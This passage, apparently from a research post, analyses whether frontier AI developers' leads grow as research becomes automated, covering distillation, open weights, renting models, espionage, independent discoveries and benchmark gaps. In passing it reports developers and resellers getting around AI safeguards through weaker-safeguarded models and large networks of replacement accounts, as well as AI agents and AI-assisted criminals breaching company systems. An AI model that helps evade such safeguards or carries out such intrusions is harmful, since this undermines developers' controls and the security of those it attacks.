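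A leader therefore has much more to lose from distillation once its models can do research well, and a strong reason to keep those models in-house. Defences may also help. Anthropic says Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. It also says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable because its safeguards got in the way, and switched to models whose safeguards it thought were weaker. But Fable's safeguards target hacking. Blocking requests for ordinary research code would be harder, because many paying customers need the same help.

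### What a release tells rivals

Rivals can also learn from a product without using any of its answers. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. At a 10% chance of success, it returns $5 million on average, so it isn't worth funding. If a competitor then releases a product that does the same thing, and this raises the estimated chance of success to 60%, the average return rises to $30 million. The project is now worth funding, even though the competitor has disclosed no method.

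Academics nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, even though, as Ho notes, they didn't know its detailed architecture, loss functions or training innovations. They trained their program, RoseTTAFold, on 64 chips for four weeks, which Ho estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, so the missing details probably mattered. DeepMind published those details on the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

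DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so both delays understate its lead.

R1 isn't a clean example of reverse engineering either. Analyses of the phrases that models overuse suggest that DeepSeek trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's. Ho isn't sure how much to trust this method, which has also linked Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's. If the analyses are correct about DeepSeek, the company may have benefited both from knowing that o1 existed and from training on OpenAI's outputs.

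Rivals can spot a new kind of ability in a product much more easily than a cheaper training method. Everyone who used o1 could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered. If a company instead finds a way to halve its training costs, it may release a somewhat better model or a cheaper one, and rivals can't tell whether the cause was a better method, more chips or a thinner profit margin. Much of the progress automated researchers might make would be cost reductions like this.

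Ho argues that spillovers can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, citing an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for algorithmic efficiency, but the estimate suggests that firms get only part of the benefit of research that others pay for.

Automated researchers would speed up this kind of reconstruction, just as they would help a rival follow up a former employee's hint. But by the time the follower finishes, a leader that also has automated researchers will have advanced further than OpenAI could in the four months after o1. The leader could also use its discoveries in its own research for months before any product revealed them.

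### Publication and open weights in 2026

AI developers still publish methods, and some of the most useful papers come from companies that are behind. DeepSeek has published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. In the technical report it released with its V4 model in 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models, according to Lawfare.

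A leader that publishes little but reads all its rivals' papers learns more than it reveals, so followers that publish openly can help keep themselves behind. They may still have good reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers and customers, but publishing doesn't obviously help them catch up on methods.

Some developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, change it, and see the full probabilities that the original form of distillation uses. They also learn the model's design, which they need to run it, but not what data the developer used, which experiments failed, or how the training went.

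Companies keep changing their policies on open models. Meta argued for them in 2024 and then moved towards closed ones. By April 2026 it planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its next generation, according to Epoch AI. Baidu had committed to closed models but opened one after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has released most of its models openly since mid-2024 while keeping its best ones closed. In May 2026 Anthropic described a wider move by Chinese developers towards keeping their best models proprietary.

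American companies also still release model weights. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, a December 2026 article by The Rundown AI, reports that Amazon's new open model passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

Open weights matter more once a model can do research. A developer in any country could run an open AI researcher on its own chips, and no company could later take it away. Every developer with chips would then have AI researchers at least as good as the best open model. If that model stays only a few months behind the leader, no follower with chips has to start from nothing. If Alibaba and others keep withholding the weights of their best models, followers will depend more on what the leaders agree to sell.

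### Renting the leader's AI researchers

A rival that pays for access to the best automated researcher benefits whenever the leader releases a better one. The rival gets the results of the leader's methods without learning the methods or having to train a student model to imitate the leader's model.

Renting AI researchers is particularly useful to a developer short of chips, because they run on another company's chips. In the earlier example based on Dean's forecast, a follower with half the leader's compute used 6 units for AI researchers and had 14.5 left for experiments, about 40% of what the leader had for experiments. If it rented the same researchers, it could use all 20.5 units for experiments, raising its share to nearly 60% of the leader's. But it would need the money to rent them, and it would have to give another company's model access to its research.

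Chinese developers already use Claude for their own AI research, according to Anthropic. In its September report, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build its internal systems for model development and to advance research on model design, and that SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this sped up their research.

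Rivals in the United States may also be renting from each other. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that if Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models, they do so as part of a deal over compute. Such a deal would point to a weakness in the case for self-reinforcing leads, because a developer that needs more chips may have to buy them from a rival, which can ask for access to the developer's models in return.

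Developers usually use contracts to limit what rivals do with their models. Leading developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic says resellers get around these rules by running large networks of accounts, including one with more than 20,000 at a time, and by replacing accounts that are banned. Terms of use are easier to enforce against a large American competitor, which has assets to lose and staff who might report a breach, but it may also have permission to train on the outputs.

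A leader can avoid these problems by not selling the model at all. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to do this more often, and think some of the most advanced systems might stay in-house for as long as they are in use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can replace them may be worth more inside the company than on the market.

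Claude Mythos is the best-known restricted model so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws, not to prevent distillation. By September the company had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, while it was finding campaigns to distil its generally available models. This is decent evidence that restricting access prevents distillation, although Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

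The restriction does much less to keep Anthropic's research ability from rivals. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A rival developer that wants help with training code can use Fable, unless Anthropic refuses to serve that developer.

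Anthropic's latest restriction could affect rivals more. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic can still use these models itself, but it will wait 14 days before using each one for capabilities research. Its researchers could therefore be using a new model during the pause while outside customers still have the old one.

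The pause is meant to prevent misuse, but it would affect a renter the same way if Anthropic were trying to protect its lead. If progress is twice as fast as before, six months without access would put the renter's AI researchers behind the ones Anthropic uses by what was previously a year of progress. The gap may open slowly, because Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

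A leading developer that stops renting out its models can deny followers good AI researchers only if they can't rent them elsewhere. OpenAI and Google both sell strong models, so a follower can rent the best one available. To cut followers off, all the leading developers would have to withhold their models at about the same time. Each would lose revenue, and a developer slightly behind the others would have a good reason to sell its own. Competition between leaders might therefore let followers keep renting strong models for longer than any one leader would like.

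### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, even if the developer has never released it. The thief can run the model without safeguards, adapt it and distil it freely, but still doesn't know how to train the next one.

Stolen methods have the opposite limitations. A rival that steals training code, experiment records or design documents may be able to improve every model it trains from then on, but it needs the compute to train them. Methods are also easier to transfer than weights. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, while a description of a valuable training method might fit on a few pages.

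The public cases mostly involve documents and access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A federal jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026. The files he took covered Google's AI chips and the systems that run them in its data centres. xAI's 2025 lawsuit over a former engineer who joined OpenAI also concerned confidential files.

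In one of two incidents that became public in October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested...*). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden microphone would pick up plans and perhaps descriptions of methods, which a company can't encrypt while its executives are discussing them.

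The other incident involved Cathedral, a security startup whose AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, the agents got in in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it exposed no model weights or source code. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for reporting security flaws. Internal messages could still help a rival, because researchers may use them to discuss which experiments worked.

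None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of weights. Some thefts are probably missing from the public record, because companies and governments don't always disclose them and a careful thief may leave no trace. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood distinguished traditional espionage from newer methods such as distillation, and said he expected Chinese efforts to escalate. A developer that can get most of what it wants through fake accounts has less reason to attempt a difficult theft, but theft becomes more attractive if leading developers stop selling access to their best models.

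AI also makes theft easier. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who used Claude against other companies. In one case they went from a stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another they took more than a terabyte of data, as much as the weights of that trillion-parameter model take up. AI developers presumably guard their weights far better than these victims guarded their data, and they can also use AI for defence.

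The report also describes a Russian espionage group that used AI throughout its operations. The group stole a software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the product's design, its parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. A trained AI model is much harder to understand than most software, so stolen weights would probably reveal less about how their developer made them. Stolen training code could reveal a lot, and a thief's own AI researchers could explain it and fill in missing parts.

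Once AI does most of the research, a rival could copy the leader's research workforce by stealing the weights of its best internal model. With a fifth of the leader's chips, the rival could run a fifth as many of the same AI researchers. The stolen model would fall behind as the leader improved its own, but the rival could also use it to look for improvements. Automation might therefore remove most of the employees who could leak a method while leaving a single file that would be more useful to a rival than any one of them.

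### OpenAI and Anthropic make the same discoveries

Secrecy does not protect an idea if rivals can discover it independently, and two pairs of discoveries in late 2026 suggest that the leading developers often can.

3-SAT is the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst-case solving time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

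OpenAI released its result on 26 October. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October without human input. If that date is right, the model can't have learned the idea from OpenAI's release. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), but they had already seen a solution.

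The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell how similar the two discoveries were.

AI systems at different companies could find the same results because they learn from much of the same scientific literature and most have similar designs and training. Their developers also give them the same famous problems at about the same time. Lambert expects a company's own agents to duplicate one another's work, and rivals' agents may duplicate it too, arriving at the company's secrets on their own.

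Two coincidences don't show how often this happens. Companies have good reason to announce a famous mathematical result, but a training method that only one of them has found will probably stay secret, so anyone who judges from announcements alone will overestimate how much the companies' discoveries overlap. A proof also needs few experiments because a computer can check each step, whereas a new way to train large models may need many expensive test runs to show whether it works.

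OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the best-funded developers in the world, and both used models that other companies couldn't rent. A rough calculation shows why their experience may not carry over to a smaller developer. Suppose the leader needs an average of three months to find a particular method, and that each developer has a constant chance of finding it in any month. Suppose also that research speed rises with compute to the power 0.78, as in the commenter's guess for automated research. If m is a rival's average time in months, its chance of finding the method within T months of the leader is:

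1 − e^(−T/m)

| Rival's compute relative to the leader's | Average time to find the method | Chance within 3 months of the leader | Chance within a year of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 months | 63% | 98% |
| One fifth | 11 months | 25% | 68% |
| One tenth | 18 months | 15% | 49% |

On these numbers, secrecy protects a method from an equally large rival for only a few months. A rival with a tenth of the compute has about an even chance of still lacking the method after a year, and the leader could have found several more by then. The calculation also assumes that the smaller rival's AI researchers are as good as the leader's. If the rival can't rent or copy the leader's best model, it is less likely to find the method in that time. If the method's value shows only in training runs too large for the rival's chips, the rival may not find it until it has more of them.

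## Whether the gaps between developers have widened

If compute leads reinforce themselves, gaps between developers should grow as AI research becomes more automated, first between developers with very unequal compute, such as American and Chinese companies. If leads stay limited, followers should stay about as many months behind as before, provided the ratio of their compute to the leader's doesn't change.

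The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a developer seven months behind the leader trails by about 8 points. If the leader and the follower both doubled their pace, a seven-month lag would be a gap of about 16 points.

Points also convert roughly into compute. At Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, a developer with ten times its rival's compute and equally good methods should be about 15 points ahead. A wider gap would suggest the leader also has better methods, while a narrower one would suggest the follower gets more points from its compute, through better methods, distillation or tuning its models to the benchmarks.

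### The leading American developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have traded the lead on the index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Anthropic regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and about a week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models top the index, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch gave them some of its own work.

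The overall score does not show some differences that matter for automated research, so a company could tie with a rival on it and still have better automated AI researchers. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a newer benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering.

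OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025 but has not gained a clear lead in model performance. This is only weak evidence against self-reinforcing leads, because even twice the training compute would add only 4 or 5 points to a model's score, and the uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than that.

xAI is a better example of how little a compute advantage can buy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released a month later. Both estimates are speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute and still scored 2.6 points lower.

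### American and Chinese models

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic thinks a gap of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028, which overlaps with only the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. CAISI's figure is close to Epoch's long-run average, so there is no sign in these estimates that the gap had widened by spring 2026.

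Some published figures suggest that the performance gap between US and Chinese models has almost closed. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 15% early in the year, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

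These figures are inconsistent. Stanford's 2.7% is for March, when Bloomberg's estimate was presumably between 9% and 15%. Percentages also give little indication of how far behind a developer is in time. An 8-point gap on Epoch's index is only about 5% of the leader's score, but a developer gaining 14 points a year would take about seven months to make up 8 points.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It did much worse in hacking tests run by the British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it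 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20.

If safeguards kept Moonshot from distilling hacking skills, Kimi K3's hacking scores might be closer to what the company can achieve without a teacher model. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking.

There is a large gap in compute between developers, but it is less clear whether it has widened. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, is probably much less short of chips than MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The difference in training compute between the top American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. Data on total compute are too sparse to show a trend, but Anson Ho tentatively guesses that the ratio has stayed about the same.

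The limited view predicts a steady compute ratio with a steady lag. So does the two-developer model with r below 1, once growth has settled, even if the developers share nothing. But in that model, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be about 23 months behind. The measured lag is about a third of that, so Chinese developers must be getting a lot from elsewhere or using their compute much better than the model assumes.

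Some of that help may soon shrink. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation.

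If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether automation is the cause. Delays caused by restrictions on compute and distillation would show that both matter, but not that the American lead reinforces itself, because the US government and American companies would have widened it deliberately.

### Open and closed models

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models partly repeats the last comparison. The data are better, though, because Epoch AI has estimated this gap twice on the same index. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open models were three months and about 7 points behind on average. Between January and late May 2026, they were four months and 8 points behind. The 90% confidence interval for the 8-point estimate is 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed.

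Four months is a low estimate of the lag. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from resampled data, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months.

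Later measurements are narrower. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more estimates, one for hacking and one for a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Date in 2026 | What the test measured | Lag of open models | Source |
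|---|---|---|---|
| June | General ability | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September | Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The tests in the table differ too much to show a trend. AISI did report that the lag has narrowed, from a range of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models to one with a maximum of seven months. The seven-month figure comes from long, multi-step attacks, where Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only matched a Claude model from November 2025, while on short tasks it matched one from February 2026. Research also consists of long tasks, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to how far behind an AI researcher built on an open model would be.

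The 3.4-month lag in the first row has a different limitation. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 reached it, Claude Fable 5 was at 60. The lag doesn't include the time open models will take to get from 51 to 60, because that is unknown when the lag is calculated.

The training compute gap is large here too. Epoch's estimates for three leading open models from December 2025 and January 2026 (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5) imply that GPT-5 took 11 to 16 times as much compute as each of them. If the developers had used the same methods, that ratio would produce a gap of 16 to 18 points. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which corresponds to only about 3.4 times the effective compute. On these rough numbers, open developers were getting three to five times as much measured performance from each unit of training compute.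 Ho guesses that distillation provides about the same gain.

### What public scores leave out

Some of that apparent efficiency may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Distillation could have a similar effect if followers collect answers mainly on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test.

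Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. The best score on Epoch's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Once the leaders get close to 100%, followers will close the gap on that test even if they are falling behind in general. This is less of a problem for an index that combines many benchmarks, as long as its makers keep adding harder ones.

A larger problem is that Epoch can only rank models with enough public results, and the leading developers withhold some of their best models. During Anthropic's pause on releases, its public score may stay the same while its internal models improve. Trailing developers would then seem to be catching up even if the real gap were growing.

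A stable gap up to May 2026 is almost no evidence about how automation affects leads, mainly because heavy automation is so recent. AI still led only 1% of Anthropic's research in March 2026, and Epoch's estimate for open models stops in late May. The public frontier had not sped up by then either. In Epoch's data, the top score rose from about 153.5 in mid-November 2025 to 159.4 in late April 2026, in line with the earlier pace of 14 points a year.

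The frontier has moved faster since. Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. Epoch's score for a given model can shift a little over time (GPT-6 Astra's went from 166 to 169), so perhaps 3 points of the rise since April are not real progress. The gain is then 12 to 15 points in six and a half months, or roughly 21 to 27 a year.

At that pace, a follower six months behind is 11 to 13 points behind instead of 7. The leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from about threefold to fivefold to sevenfold. In October, Epoch estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking. If the lag in general ability is similar, the capability gap has probably widened since the spring, even though the lag in months has changed little. Epoch hasn't updated its general estimate for open models since May, so this is an inference from two different tests.

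This kind of widening wouldn't settle the argument. Followers that stay six months behind a frontier moving nearly twice as fast must have sped up too, by automating their own research or using the leaders' models. Under the strong form of the argument, leads would also grow in months.

The index has sped up before, with a 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 and says roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Open models didn't fall behind for long, and their lag was smallest in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. But that acceleration came largely from an idea that rivals could recognise in the product and rebuild. A leader that speeds up by running more AI researchers may be much harder to copy.

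### The falling cost of catching up

Followers can stay close with so little compute partly because repeating an achievement takes less compute than being first. MIRI estimates, from models released between 2023 and 2025, that the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that score and how quickly this minimum fell. The median rate across the scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

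The individual results range from about twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. If the first model to reach a score used much more compute than it needed, almost any later model will look like a huge improvement.

Removing both models left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that these models explained the result. The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate's author gives a best guess of 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

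Epoch estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched its score with about an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same score would fall roughly 4,000-fold in a year. Such numbers can easily mislead, because much of the difference could be due to Anthropic's choices in training Claude, or to DeepSeek's training on other companies' outputs.

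The measured lags allow a rough check of MIRI's range. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model in about nine months. At 60-fold it takes under seven months, and at the standard threefold rate for algorithmic progress it takes more than two years. Lags of four to ten months fit MIRI's range far better than they fit the threefold rate, so followers seem to be benefiting from more than the general improvement in methods.

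A follower may not be able to overtake the leader as quickly as it catches up, because distillation and imitation only work if another developer has gone first. If leaders stop releasing their best models, the cost of catching up may start to fall more slowly.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's delay in training its next model will provide a small test. The company has put off pretraining by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, needs a great deal of compute at once. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

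If Anthropic's progress depends mainly on large training runs, the delay should set it back up to six weeks against OpenAI, or 2 to 3 points on the index at the recent pace. If progress depends more on better methods, Anthropic could make up some of this by using the chips intended for pretraining to run its AI researchers and their experiments. Its next model would then start training later but with better methods.

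In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Their forecast is about when such capabilities arrive, so it doesn't show how much ground Anthropic would lose to OpenAI.

The two companies are close enough that even a small loss could change which of them leads, so a change in the lead would be less informative than what happened afterwards. If OpenAI moved ahead and its lead kept growing after Anthropic resumed training, without OpenAI gaining extra chips, that would look like a self-reinforcing lead. If Anthropic caught up within a few months, that would suggest that leads between companies of this size don't last.

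Outsiders may struggle to tell which of these happens. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is nearly 12 points wide, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is well within the uncertainty of a single score. Anthropic could also finish the model but keep it in-house, and its public scores would then make the delay look longer than it was.
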